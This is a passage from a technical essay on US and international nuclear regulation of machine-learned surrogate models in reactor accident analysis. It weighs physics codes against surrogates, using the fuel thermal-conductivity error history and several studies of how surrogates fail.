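Section 50.59 does not apply where another regulation sets more specific criteria for a change, as section 50.46 does for emergency cooling models. The 50 °F threshold for significant errors also applies to deliberate changes, and owners must add the absolute values of successive changes and errors. If a learned closure relation raises the calculated peak temperature by 30 °F and a later correction lowers it by 30 °F, the total is 60 °F and the owner must report within 30 days. Many plants' technical specifications also list the approved methods for setting the operating limits of each new fuel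 load, and replacing one of those methods with a surrogate normally requires a license amendment.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed a rule that would lift the eighth condition for owners with an acceptable program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification under a new section 50.221. According to the proposal, this would allow for "the evaluation of advanced modeling methods through structured processes rather than fixed requirements". That wording does not limit the option to physics codes. Owners could then use a surrogate in a plant's safety analysis without the NRC first reviewing that model, and the protection would depend on how demanding the program was.

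The same proposal would set numerical tests for physical changes to the plant. For example, an owner relying on risk figures would have to show that a change adds less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of core damage. A calculation method has no equivalent number, since a bad calculation leaves the owner and the NRC wrong about the plant's risk but doesn't by itself raise that risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that removing prescriptive requirements must not accidentally introduce new vulnerabilities. Public comments closed on August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

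Some newer plants already have an alternative to the section 50.59 criteria for evaluating changes. In Regulatory Guide 1.261, issued in June, the NRC (2026) accepted an industry procedure for plants licensed with a particular risk-informed method. Section 50.59 still applies to the rest of the fleet.

### Guidance on AI since the review

An NRC working group then considered how to fill the gaps. Dennis (2025) presented its views at a public workshop that September, in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. Of the nine options it had discussed, the group preferred a technical report in the NRC's NUREG series, a research letter, interim guidance for reviewers, a desk guide for staff, or a single regulatory guide covering AI in general. It was least interested in revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus standards for AI, making no changes, or writing new regulations.

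These preferences make a dedicated AI regulation unlikely in the near term. They also favor documents that the NRC can issue relatively quickly, several of which would be advice to its own staff. Dennis recommended starting with topics where AI was already close to affecting regulated work, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. He acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete. Early meetings, draft reports, and the NRC's past evaluations of machine learning had helped.

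Most of the visible progress since then has been on condition monitoring, which uses plant data to spot equipment that is starting to fail. In February 2026 the NRC published a report on how closely to scrutinize such systems, based on how much the equipment matters to risk, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts, what would happen if it failed, and how mature the technology is. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March presentation of the draft report on a tabletop exercise that had examined machine-learned condition monitoring. In May, a framework for evaluating machine learning for condition monitoring was still under development. A surrogate for accident analysis could be graded in much the same way, but its errors would be harder to notice, because the accident it models will probably never happen, while a monitoring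 system's errors will eventually show up when its output is compared with the actual state of the equipment.

The September 2026 workshop, which the NRC (2026) announced as an information meeting, did not change the rules. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, spoke mostly about saving staff time. On AI used by applicants and plant owners, she said the NRC needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail". These questions don't specify how much evidence an applicant needs. A refreshed AI strategy was due within months.

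Anyone searching for that strategy may need a new term. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of September 29 led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The new term covers the same technologies and does not imply abilities beyond those of people, so it would include a small network that predicts pipe friction. The page, which the agency last updated in November, lists a steering committee, the September workshop and a 2025 strategic plan as accomplishments, but no guidance on AI calculations.

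### Grading AI by consequence and autonomy

In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published a joint statement of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sorts AI systems into four regions by how seriously a failure could affect safety or security and how independently the system acts. The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that acceptance by one regulator does not commit the others.

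A surrogate used for licensing seems to belong in region three, where a failure could be serious but people can check the output before acting on it. The paper's examples for this region are AI systems that help design or maintain safety systems. Because a hidden error could significantly affect safety, the paper calls for "a robust verification process" for any output. Region four covers systems such as AI-optimized reactor protection, where people might not be able to check the output in time.

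Safety analysts have time to check a surrogate's results, since a licensing review lasts months or years, but they may lack an independent way to do so. An analyst who uses a surrogate for a million cases because the physics code is too slow can't check them all with the code. Checking a sample, or every case near the limit, might be enough, but the paper doesn't specify how much checking would count as robust.

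The regulators also say in the paper that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They advise using the simplest suitable technology, and using conventional systems to limit AI outputs so that an unexpected failure does no harm. They seem to have been thinking mainly of control systems. A surrogate with fixed parameters and a few dozen inputs is easier to test than a system that keeps learning while it runs a plant, and analysts can measure the surrogate's error against the physics code at as many points as their computing time allows. The advice to use the simplest suitable technology still applies where 59 runs of the code would be enough.

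The paper also warns that a low-consequence label can mislead. In its example, an AI system reduces maintenance on a turbine, which is not a safety system. The turbine then trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often.

### Trials in Britain and at the Nuclear Energy Agency

British nuclear law largely sets goals. The operator must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable and justify its approach in a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe. The operator has more freedom over methods than under Appendix K, but less certainty in advance about what the regulator will accept.

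The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran a regulatory sandbox to find out what such an argument might look like for AI. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed application before anyone seeks approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two groups of uses, reading X-ray images of welds and characterizing radioactive waste. All used narrow machine-learned models that stop learning once trained. The participants found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with British regulation. ONR adds that this is not a formal regulatory position and that compatibility depends on the detailed design.

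In the weld case, the goal was to detect 90 percent of the defects that matter with 95 percent confidence, which is the current industry standard. The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 code runs. A detector that finds only 90 percent of defects has a 0.9ⁿ chance of finding all n in a test, which falls below 5 percent at n = 29. A network would therefore need to find 29 out of 29 representative defects, or miss at most one out of 46. The test is the same whether a person or a network reads the image. Even 29 real examples may be hard to collect, since good manufacturing produces few defects, so the participants discussed using synthetic data or data from other applications. Accident analysis has a similar shortage of data from severe conditions.

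In one of the waste cases, a network picks out particular items and a separate gamma detector checks how radioactive they are. The network currently detects about 80 percent of these items, while the existing manual process has a record of sending no items to the wrong place. The second check makes a mediocre network more acceptable, but as ONR describes the arrangement, it would not necessarily catch items the network misses. A surrogate that selects accident cases for a physics code has the same weakness.

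Some of the findings would apply directly to surrogates. Moving a model to a new use requires a fresh assessment, and a change in the incoming data can invalidate earlier evidence even if the model is unchanged. The operator also remains legally accountable when a contractor supplies the AI. ONR summarizes research it commissioned and published in April 2026, whose conclusions are more cautious than the sandbox's. Where an AI failure would have significant consequences, the research found no suitable way to assure safety from the AI alone, though combining AI with other technologies could make a wide range of uses possible.

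The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, ran a similar exercise called RegLab with regulators, plant operators and technology specialists from several countries. They considered an AI system that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they also discussed using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. For high-stakes decisions, they wanted several independent barriers, such as checking the AI's output against physics models or fixed rules, or using the AI only as a secondary analysis. They concluded that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough when the consequences are serious.

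This seems to support the traditional view that a physics code should decide, but only fairly weakly, because the participants were discussing a hypothetical monitoring system in workshops and did not compare a surrogate with a code. They also suggested forming a group to write technical guidance on uncertainty and validation for AI, which would make little sense if they thought AI could never be relied on in its own right.

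### Reactors that start outside the NRC

Some new American reactors will first operate under the authority of the Department of Energy or the Department of War, the current name for the Department of Defense. Both have long regulated their own reactors. Sections 50.46 and 50.59 apply to NRC applicants and licensees, so a reactor that runs only under one of these departments must meet that department's requirements instead. Its analysts might therefore get a surrogate accepted under different rules.

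The NRC's requirements apply again if the developer wants an NRC license for a commercial version. A May 2025 executive order told the agency to create a faster route for designs that either department has tested and shown to work safely, and the NRC (2026) proposed a rule for this in April. Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance*, a law firm's summary of the accompanying draft guidance, says that applicants would still have to submit a complete application and comply with every applicable NRC requirement. But NRC staff could adjust the "focus and depth" of their review where a department had already examined the design.

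An analysis method would therefore face the same formal requirements, but it might not get the same scrutiny. The draft covers ten topics, including quality assurance, the amount of radioactive material an accident could release, and the resulting doses. Suppose a developer had used a surrogate to calculate fuel temperatures for the Department of Energy, and those temperatures determined the release. The draft lets NRC reviewers decide how far to rely on the department's acceptance. If they concentrated on other parts of the application, they might never test the surrogate.

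NRC staff can raise such a problem early. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) reports that guidance signed in December 2025 allows NRC staff to observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and submit input. Critics of the new arrangement had worried that the NRC would not be able to double-check the departments' conclusions. Brooke Poole Clark, a former NRC general counsel, said the guidance shows that the agency's own licensing process remains in place.

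Measurements from a reactor that has run could support a surrogate more strongly than any evidence available for a design that hasn't been built. They would mostly come from normal operation and mild disturbances, so a developer could use them to show that the surrogate predicts ordinary fuel temperatures well, but would need other evidence for the accidents that determine whether the plant gets a license.

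## Why should the physics code decide, and do its own failures weaken the case?

Nobody can measure the accidents that decide a license, so the final number has to come from a model that extrapolates beyond its data. Defenders of the traditional view think a physics code can extrapolate more safely than a surrogate. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others, and the codes' own record is a good test of them.

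### Laws that hold where there are no data

In *AI + Safety*, a position paper for the certification company DNV, Agrell, Hafver and Pedersen (2018) argue that knowledge of causes lets engineers extrapolate with more confidence well beyond existing observations. In their example, a model trained on every drive of a professional golf tour could predict the next drive well, but not how far a drive would go on the moon. Someone who has the equation for the ball's flight can calculate that distance by lowering the gravity and removing the air.

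Conservation of energy does the same for a fuel rod. The rod in the earlier example gives off 18 kilowatts per square meter after shutdown, or about 540 watts per meter of length for a typical rod. Each meter needs about 200 joules to warm by 1 °C, so if all cooling stops, the rod heats up by 2.7 °C per second. Starting from 600 °C, it reaches the 1204 °C limit after about 220 seconds, or somewhat sooner if the heat from zirconium reacting with steam is included. We can make this estimate without testing an uncooled reactor. Nothing in an ordinary network trained on rods that had some cooling would force its answer to agree with the estimate.

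The objection is that physics codes are only partly made of such laws. Golf on the moon is an easy problem because there is no air, so the equation doesn't need drag and lift coefficients, which come from experiments. A loss-of-coolant accident is more like golf on Venus. The equation would still hold there, but the air is more than 50 times as dense as ours, so the coefficients would have to describe flows that nobody has tested with a golf ball. An analyst can get the figure of under four minutes without cooling from the energy balance, but whether a partly cooled rod peaks at 2110 °F or 2210 °F depends on the heat transfer coefficient, which comes from a closure relation that is also valid only over a limited range.

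Coveney and Highfield (2021), in *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)*, conclude that computer models are most powerful in fields that are relatively simple and firmly grounded in theory. This supports relying on some parts of a physics code much more than others. The description fits heat conduction through a metal tube but not violent boiling around a hot fuel bundle, which is why reactor analysts have relied for decades on tables of measured critical heat flux.

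Engineers can also build some conservation laws into a network, often by penalizing violations during training. This makes violations smaller but doesn't rule them out, though some designs satisfy a law exactly. Any model that enforces the law therefore has the advantage.

### Too few accidents to learn from

Machine learning has done best where data are plentiful and single mistakes do little harm, as in advertising. Agrell and colleagues point out that safety engineering has little data on severe events, which are rare and which engineers work hard to keep rare. They consider ordinary data-driven methods inappropriate for decisions about such events. *The Enduring Value of the Nuclear Engineer*, a blog post by an engineer in safety analysis, likewise calls current AI "structurally weakest" in accidents beyond the design basis, where physical reasoning has to make up for missing data.

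This is a strong argument against surrogates trained only on measurements. It is much weaker against surrogates of a code, because analysts can run the code as often as their budget allows, as they did 11,000 times for the Korean severe-accident study. Agrell and colleagues similarly recommend using physics to generate the missing data and then training fast surrogates for decisions that can't wait.

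Scarce data also limit the code. At a meeting of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), Ken Geelhood of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described how his team had developed FRAPCON, the NRC's code for fuel rod behavior. One of its models predicts how much gas escapes from the fuel pellets. The team took the model's structure from a published paper, found that the paper's constants worked poorly, and adjusted four parameters until the model fitted the measurements. There were so few measurements that the team used all of them as what Geelhood called "training data", leaving none for testing. The team instead tested the model against results that arrived later, and it had passed so far.

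A reviewer would object to that procedure for a neural network, but it is easier to defend for a model with four adjustable parameters and a known physical structure, because such a model can't fit every irregularity in the data. Even so, Geelhood's team had few measurements for the most heavily used fuel, and FRAPCON predicted too little gas in some of those cases. Geelhood said it was hard to know whether this was a trend.

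### Finding the mistake

When a code is wrong, engineers can in principle find the line, formula or mesh that caused the error. In May 2008 Westinghouse informed the NRC that it had corrected an inverted term in LOCBART, one of its codes for large pipe breaks. The term was used to calculate how much heat each volume of fuel produces, and the error could have raised or lowered the calculated peak cladding temperature. Anyone who knew the equation could see the mistake and check the correction.

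A mistake in a trained network usually can't be traced to one place. The parameters don't correspond to fuel heating or steam flow, so engineers can't fix the mistake by correcting one of them. They can add training examples where the network did badly and retrain it, but this may change its answers elsewhere, so they have to repeat the tests. Coveney and Highfield complain more generally that machine learning lacks "true explanatory power".

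But someone has to suspect an error before they can trace it. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the NRC's advisory committee, noted at the 2013 meeting that FRAPCON has about 200 subroutines and that the committee could not possibly review all the details. Reviewers therefore depend heavily on comparisons with experiments, as they would with a surrogate, and two errors that cancel each other out can go undetected. The surrogate is easier to check for strange behavior, because it runs fast enough for engineers to test millions of points, which is impractical with the code.

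### Errors inherited and errors added

A surrogate adds its own error to the code's, so why would analysts use one when they can afford to run the code?

Often they shouldn't, but the extra error may be too small to matter. Suppose a code's error in the peak cladding temperature has a standard deviation of 60 °F and its surrogate adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 °F. The combined figure is

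√(60² + 10²) ≈ 61 °F

An analyst who worried mainly about the surrogate would be looking in the wrong place.

A surrogate can even be more accurate than the physics code used for licensing if it is trained on a better code. Suppose a more detailed code has an error of only 20 °F but takes a month per run, so no one can use it for a full licensing study. A surrogate of that code, with the same added error of 10 °F, would have a combined error of about 22 °F, considerably less than that of the simpler code that engineers have time to run.

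Both examples assume that the surrogate is as accurate near the peak as it is on average, and measured failures of surrogates show that this is not a safe assumption. Still, the argument from inheritance shows only that a surrogate can't validate the code it came from, not that the code must decide.

### Someone to answer for the result

The blog's author says AI "cannot own the consequence of being wrong". An engineer can defend a calculation to a regulator, explain why an assumption is pessimistic, and lose a license or reputation if the explanation is careless.

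All of this is true of the engineer, but RELAP5 can't be held responsible for the consequences either. The plant's owner answers for the number, whichever model produced it. An engineer could sign off on a surrogate after testing it thoroughly. The blog's author seems to accept this, having written that future engineers will define the tests "that determine when an AI surrogate can be trusted".

Being able to explain a result is a better reason to let the physics code decide than accountability is. An engineer who gets a surprising temperature from a code can check whether the steam flow, heat transfer coefficient and water level make sense together at each moment. A surrogate that gives only the peak temperature doesn't allow this kind of check, though one that predicts all these quantities over time would allow more. A plausible explanation can still be wrong, as the history of the fuel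 codes shows.

### Is physics a special case of data?

Joshua Kaizer, the NRC reviewer, questions whether physics-based and machine-learned models need separate standards. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, he describes a framework for machine-learned models that predict physical quantities. He assumes that any framework people can use to assess these models would also work for physics-based ones. He therefore treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models, in which "more information is known than the current data reveals".

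Suppose two models fit the same 50 experiments equally well, but only one conserves energy. Under Kaizer's approach, a reviewer would ask both developers the same questions, such as why anyone should trust the model between and beyond the 50 points. The developer of the energy-conserving model can answer partly with evidence from outside the experiments, namely what physicists know about energy. The other developer would need more experiments or a narrower range of use.

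Kaizer also criticizes most existing frameworks for relying on past experience and expert judgment, which makes them "data-driven" themselves and means they may miss new kinds of error. He instead starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and asks whether the developer can reasonably demonstrate each one.

If this view is right, a reviewer should ask what the developer knows beyond the data and how far that knowledge reaches, rather than whether the model is a physics code. This approach handles closure relations well because it doesn't give a fitted formula extra credit for being part of a physics code. The main objection is that calling physics a special case can make the extra information sound like a larger dataset. A conservation law applies to every experiment, including those unlike any run before, and no amount of data can establish that by itself. Kaizer's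 framework can account for this difference, though a careless reviewer might overlook it when using the framework.

### Fuel that conducted less heat than the codes assumed

The best-documented test of these arguments concerns how well the fuel pellets conduct heat. Heat travels through uranium oxide mainly as vibrations of the crystal. Radiation damage and the atoms produced by fission scatter these vibrations, so the fuel conducts heat less well with use. Engineers measure this use as burnup, the energy released per metric ton of uranium, in gigawatt-days per ton.

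Below about 2000 K, the conductivity formula in FRAPCON has roughly the form

k = 1 / (A + B × T + D)

where T is the temperature, A and B are fitted constants for fresh fuel, and D grows with burnup. At 1000 K (727 °C), A + B × T is about 0.29 with FRAPCON's constants, so fresh fuel has a conductivity of about 3.4 watts per meter per degree. At a burnup of 40, D is about 0.13 and the conductivity falls to 2.4.

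For an evenly heated pellet, the center is hotter than the surface by

ΔT = q / (4πk)

where q is the power per meter of rod. At 15 kilowatts per meter the difference is about 350 °C in fresh fuel and 500 °C in the used fuel. This treats k as constant through the pellet, so it is only a rough estimate. Paul Clifford of the NRC staff gave the committee a rule of thumb of 58 °F for every 10 gigawatt-days per ton, which comes to about 130 °C at a burnup of 40.

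The extra heat matters when a pipe breaks. In this example, the pellet's average temperature is about 75 °C higher than a calculation for fresh fuel would show. If the heat stored in the pellet spread evenly through the rod before any escaped, the cladding would end up about 60 °C (110 °F) hotter, which is more than twice the threshold for a significant error.

The older fuel codes left out D, and their developers had some reason to. Lokken and Courtright's early survey, *A Review of the Effects of Burnup on the Thermal Conductivity*, reported that radiation damage strongly reduces conductivity below 500 °C. Above that temperature, where most commercial fuel operates, much of the damage heals quickly, and researchers generally considered the remaining effect minimal. Clifford said the test data were still inconclusive when the NRC approved the older codes.

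Better data came mainly from Halden, a research reactor in Norway, where experimenters drilled into fuel pellets and inserted thermocouples. Before 1990 its publicly available tests had reached a burnup of only about 40, and the NRC eventually allowed American plants to reach 62. During the 1990s the Halden measurements showed that heavily used fuel ran hotter than the codes predicted.

The first correction was too small. In 1992 researchers published measurements on fresh fuel with imitation fission products added, and in 1997 Geelhood's laboratory put a formula based on that work into FRAPCON. Later measurements on fuel used in a reactor showed a larger drop in conductivity, and the laboratory revised the formula in 2003.

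Comparisons with experiments had not exposed the problem earlier. Temperatures inside fuel are hard to measure, so developers relied heavily on the gas that escapes from the pellets, which a laboratory can collect by puncturing a used rod. Gas escapes faster from hot fuel, so codes that calculated temperatures too low would also have predicted too little gas. Developers made up for this by raising the modeled rate at which gas moved through the fuel. The gas predictions then matched the measurements, but the temperatures were still wrong, and so was the stored heat that the accident analysis needed.

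At the 2013 meeting, committee member Sam Armijo suggested that calibration against used fuel had put the effect into the codes "somewhere". Clifford agreed that it had for gas release, but said other results would have suffered. When FRAPCON's predicted temperatures rose, its developers also had to refit the gas release model.

#### From the first notices to the repair

*Response to NRC Letter* (Harrison, 2012), which sets out GE's position, says the company started evaluating the problem in late 2006. GE submitted a replacement code called PRIME in January 2007, and the NRC approved it three years later. In October 2009 the NRC alerted the rest of the industry with Information Notice 2009-23, which warned that safety analyses that ignored the effect could be less conservative than people had understood.

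At that time, Westinghouse told its customers about a possible issue but had not concluded that there was one. In December 2011 it reported that the effect could raise the calculated peak cladding temperature at one plant by more than 100 °F. The NRC then said in a second notice, 2011-21, that the error could push some plants' results above the 2200 °F limit. In February 2012 it asked 11 plants for new analyses. All of them used Westinghouse's realistic models and had reported peaks above 2000 °F, within 200 °F of the limit.

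The size of the error varied widely. Westinghouse told the NRC in June 2012 that the estimated change for its newer AP1000 design was 139 °F, in an evaluation that also considered the lower power of older rods. By the time of the 2013 meeting, the staff had received 50 to 60 reports, with estimates from little or no effect up to 200 or 300 °F. GE found only small effects in its boiling-water reactors, where the highest calculated temperatures occur at moderate burnup. Beyond that point, the permitted power falls quickly enough to more than offset the poorer conductivity.

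Westinghouse estimated the effect by comparing its approved fuel code, PAD 4.0, with a version that included the missing physics. It checked the modified version against another approved code and later developed PAD 5.0, which has the effect built in. The *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Westinghouse Electric Company* (2019) confirms that the correction alone would have put some plants over the 2200 °F limit. These plants stayed below it once the analyses also accounted for the lower power of older rods, which earlier analyses had not done. The inspectors accepted this and found that Westinghouse's treatment of the problem met the requirements.

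So there is no evidence that any plant would have exceeded the limit in a real accident. But the plants' owners identified the offsetting margin after they learned of the error. The original analyses had passed despite a significant mistake, and a margin that nobody had counted happened to be large enough to cover it.

Clifford said the root cause was the continued use of old codes "well beyond their range of applicability". He suggested that the NRC perhaps shouldn't have allowed a burnup of 62 if it had data only up to 40. Revoking approval of an old code was difficult because plants' technical specifications cite it. Westinghouse had already found in 1996 that two of PAD's cladding models were not conservative enough at high burnup, according to an earlier NRC notice.

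When the NRC approved PRIME, it required GE to report every five years on new data and show that the code's predictions and uncertainties still hold. Clifford wanted similar conditions on future codes, but the staff had not decided whether to apply them to codes already approved. Some committee members thought this was a good idea, but Armijo worried that it could turn into perpetual requalification, and Wallis worried that it would discourage research if every discovery created more paperwork.

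#### What the error says about the arguments

The old codes conserved energy and solved the correct heat conduction equation, but they used a wrong number in it. Energy conservation is the strongest argument for physics codes, and it did not protect against this error. The people who used the codes could also explain their results and answer for them, but that did not prevent the error either.

Reviewers should be careful with Kaizer's phrase about knowing more than the data reveal, and should give a model credit only for the physics its developers put into it. Researchers knew decades ago that radiation damage can reduce conductivity, but the codes did not include this effect.

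The case for traceability is stronger. Once engineers accepted that the effect was real, they could add one term to one formula, run the code with and without it, and estimate the change for each plant. But the 2009 notice came about 12 years after the first version of FRAPCON with a correction, so being able to find an error did not ensure quick action.

A surrogate would probably have done no better. One trained on the old codes would have copied their mistake, and one trained on the Halden temperatures available in the 1980s would have had no examples above a burnup of 40. A surrogate that refused inputs outside its training range might have drawn attention to the problem earlier, but so might a code with the same restriction. The case is mainly evidence against extrapolating without new measurements, with either kind of model.

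### The same accident in different hands

A code's result also depends on who uses it. Analysts decide how to divide the plant into volumes, which optional models to switch on, and how uncertain each input is. The Nuclear Energy Agency tested how much these choices matter in an exercise called BEMUSE, which ran through most of the 2000s. Expert teams from several countries first analyzed a pipe-break test at LOFT, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, so they could compare their results with measurements. They then simulated a large break at Zion, a full-size American plant, and each team gave an uncertainty range for the peak cladding temperature.

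For Zion, the ranges from all the teams overlapped only between roughly 950 and 965 °C, a span of about 15 °C (27 °F). The overlap was considerably larger without the teams that had extreme values. The teams used several different codes, but users' choices contributed to the spread even among teams with the same code.

The exercise shows that a 95 percent range can look precise and still depend heavily on which team produced it. All the common values were far below the 1204 °C limit, so the exercise doesn't show that experts disagreed about whether Zion was safe. But for a plant with only 50 °F of margin, the choice of team could decide whether it passed.

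A follow-up exercise, PREMIUM, looked at one source of the disagreement, the uncertainty of the closure relations. It focused on the stage of the accident when emergency water rises through the hot core. Teams used tests from FEBA, a German rig with 25 electrically heated rods, to estimate the uncertainty in their codes' coefficients. They then predicted tests at PERICLES, a larger French rig, without seeing the measurements. The teams arrived at very different ranges for similar coefficients, and ranges that covered the FEBA data often covered the PERICLES data less well.

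The rod from the earlier example shows how such a disagreement affects a safety margin. With a heat transfer coefficient of 50, the rod was 360 °C hotter than the steam. Suppose one team thinks this coefficient could be 10 percent too high and another thinks it could be 30 percent too high. The first team's worst case is then 400 °C above the steam temperature, and the second team's is about 514 °C above it. Both teams have the same code and data, but their upper bounds differ by about 114 °C (more than 200 °F).

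Describing a surrogate as "trained on a validated code" leaves out the mesh, options and input ranges that one team chose for the training runs. The surrogate will reproduce those choices for everyone who uses it, which makes results more consistent between users. This consistency can also hide disagreement between teams, because people who see the same answer every time may forget that another team would have trained a different model.

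### What remains of the case

Models that enforce the conservation laws differ in kind from models that don't, because those laws hold even in conditions that nobody has tested, and agreement with data cannot replace them. A network inside a code that enforces the laws can therefore belong to the first group. But the laws cover only part of any code, and the fuel codes went wrong in the part they don't cover.

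Physics codes and surrogates differ in degree in how much data they need, how easily engineers can trace their errors and how well their results can be explained. A code with a few fitted constants usually needs less data than a large network, and engineers can repair it more cleanly. How much these advantages matter depends on the particular models. A well-documented surrogate tested thoroughly within a narrow range could deserve more trust than an old code that people use far outside the conditions of the experiments used to validate it.

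The argument from accountability fails because the owner and the engineers answer for the result whether it comes from the code or a surrogate. A surrogate does inherit the code's errors and add its own, but the added error may be small, and the code that engineers can practically run may not be the best one available.

This evidence supports preferring physics codes when an accident falls outside the measured conditions, especially over a surrogate that doesn't enforce conservation laws, but it doesn't justify accepting a result just because a validated code produced it. The old fuel codes had been validated and approved, but not for the fuel that plants were eventually allowed to burn.

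## How do surrogates go wrong, and can they warn of it?

A surrogate can be within 10 °F of its code on average and still be off by 100 °F for a particular accident. Engineers can tolerate such an error if something flags it early enough for them to respond, for instance by running that case in the physics code. So they need to know what causes large errors and whether the surrogate's uncertainty estimate grows when its error does.

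Wu and colleagues list five sources of error that a surrogate adds, including noisy data and randomness in training. These usually act together, so the available methods estimate only their combined effect. Wu and colleagues also noticed that most nuclear studies that used a machine-learned surrogate to estimate a code's uncertainty left out the surrogate's own uncertainty. A 95/95 bound from such a study therefore omits one of the errors it should cover.

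### Five sources of error

Even simulated training data can be noisy. For *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026) ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations of a fuel rod and trained networks to predict how strongly 90 kinds of nuclei interact with neutrons. Each simulation followed a limited number of randomly sampled neutrons, so the calculated interaction strengths had a statistical error of 0.43 percent on average and 2.8 percent at most. A network can average out some of this noise, but one flexible enough to match every training example will reproduce it.

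Gaps in the data are common because codes are slow. *Kriging measure-valued data with sparse observations* (2025) describes a surrogate of the French code DRACCAR for the stage of a pipe-break accident when water refills the core. The analysts varied six inputs and ran the code 79 times. Splitting each input's range into a low half and a high half gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 79 random runs will miss about 18 of them. That may be acceptable if the temperature changes smoothly from one combination to the next, but we can't tell from the runs whether it does.

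The clearest recent numbers on extrapolation come from work on a molten salt fast reactor, whose fuel is dissolved in hot salt that flows through an open cavity. *An Invariant Neural-Network Eddy-Viscosity Closure with Iterative Solver Coupling* (Abulawi, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned closure relation for SAM, a fast-running plant code. The network predicts the eddy viscosity, a measure of how strongly turbulence mixes the flow. Its training data came only from seconds 11 to 69 of a detailed simulation that covers the 120 seconds after the pumps start to slow down.

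| Period tested | Position relative to the training data | Error in eddy viscosity |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 and 60 s | Inside, but held back from training | 3.5% |
| 2–10 s | Outside, with faster flow | 13.4% |
| 70–120 s | Outside, with slower flow | 28.9% |

By the end of the last period the error had reached 50 percent. The peak speed at the inlet fell only from about 0.38 to 0.31 meters per second during those 50 seconds, so an engineer who checked only that speed might have thought the network was still close to the conditions it was trained on. All these errors are differences from another simulation, not from measurements.

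In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026), every large error occurred outside the range of the training data, but many other cases outside it had small errors. Being outside that range is therefore a good reason to check a prediction, but it doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

An unsuitable model form can also cause errors inside the training range. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Operator-Based Surrogate Model for CFD*, compared four networks that imitate flow simulations of the steam generator in SMART, a small Korean reactor. Water passing the generator's coiled tubes sheds vortices from alternate sides. At an inlet speed of 0.4 meters per second, which the training data did not include, two of the networks had average velocity errors of 7.4 and 7.5 percent, but they predicted a smooth average flow with no vortices.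 The other two reproduced the vortices slightly out of step with the simulation, which added to their average errors of 8.3 and 8.7 percent.

Neural networks tend to fit slow variations before fast ones, which helps explain why the vortices are missing. The predictions still gave reliable estimates of the pressure drop across the tubes. Despite their better score, the smooth predictions would not help an engineer determine whether the vortices would shake the tubes.

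Developers can easily test how randomness in training affects a surrogate, but they often don't. Jeong and colleagues trained their surrogate for the severe-accident code MAAP four times, changing only the random seed. They counted an accident as a failure if the surrogate's predictions were less accurate than using each variable's average over that accident. Out of 1,100 test accidents, the four versions failed on 35, 53, 30 and 51. A developer who trained only once could have reported a failure rate of 2.7 percent or 4.8 percent, depending on the seed.

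### Sudden changes in the physics

Most surrogates rely on the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs. This assumption fails in reactor accidents when boiling water stops wetting the fuel, a valve opens or a tube bursts.

Suppose a code gives a peak temperature of 400 °C for small pipe breaks, which leave the cladding wet, and 900 °C for slightly larger ones, which let it dry out. A surrogate that fits a smooth curve between runs on either side of the jump will predict about 650 °C halfway, which is about 250 °C too high or too low. Extra runs narrow the range of break sizes affected, but the curve will still be wrong somewhere within it.

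*Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) reports a surrogate failure from outside the nuclear field, in a network that predicted the peak surface temperature under a moving laser beam. Its predictions were accurate on average but 91 °C too low where the beam's path reversed sharply. The developers redesigned the training data to cover such cases, which cut the error to 1.4 °C. The fix was easy once they knew where the network failed, but they learned that only by testing it in its intended task.

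The Korean severe-accident data contain many sudden changes. In one typical case, the water level in the reactor vessel hardly changes for many hours and then drops sharply between hours 15 and 20, while the temperature at the top of the core spikes. An analyst studying that accident cares most about those few hours, a small part of a 72-hour record.

### Errors that build up

A surrogate of a whole accident often works in steps, using each prediction as input for the next, so small errors accumulate. In the network that Jeong and colleagues built, the typical error grew from 0.16 percent of a variable's range after one 15-minute step to 8.3 percent after 72 hours.

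Shorter steps are easier to predict, but each accident takes more of them. In an earlier version of the network, trained only on correct inputs, the error over a whole accident was 3 to 6 times the single-step error with hourly steps and 38 to 46 times with five-minute steps. After Jeong and colleagues trained the network partly on its own imperfect outputs and changed some other settings, the share of failed accidents fell from 9.7 to 3.2 percent. They used 15-minute steps for their main results, although five-minute steps gave the lowest single-step error.

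*Neural operator surrogate models of plasma edge simulations* (2025), a study of fusion devices, found that errors in electric potential grew steadily, while errors in temperature peaked at particular events. A large error late in a simulated accident may therefore come from a particular event rather than from accumulation, so a developer can't assume that shorter simulations would avoid it.

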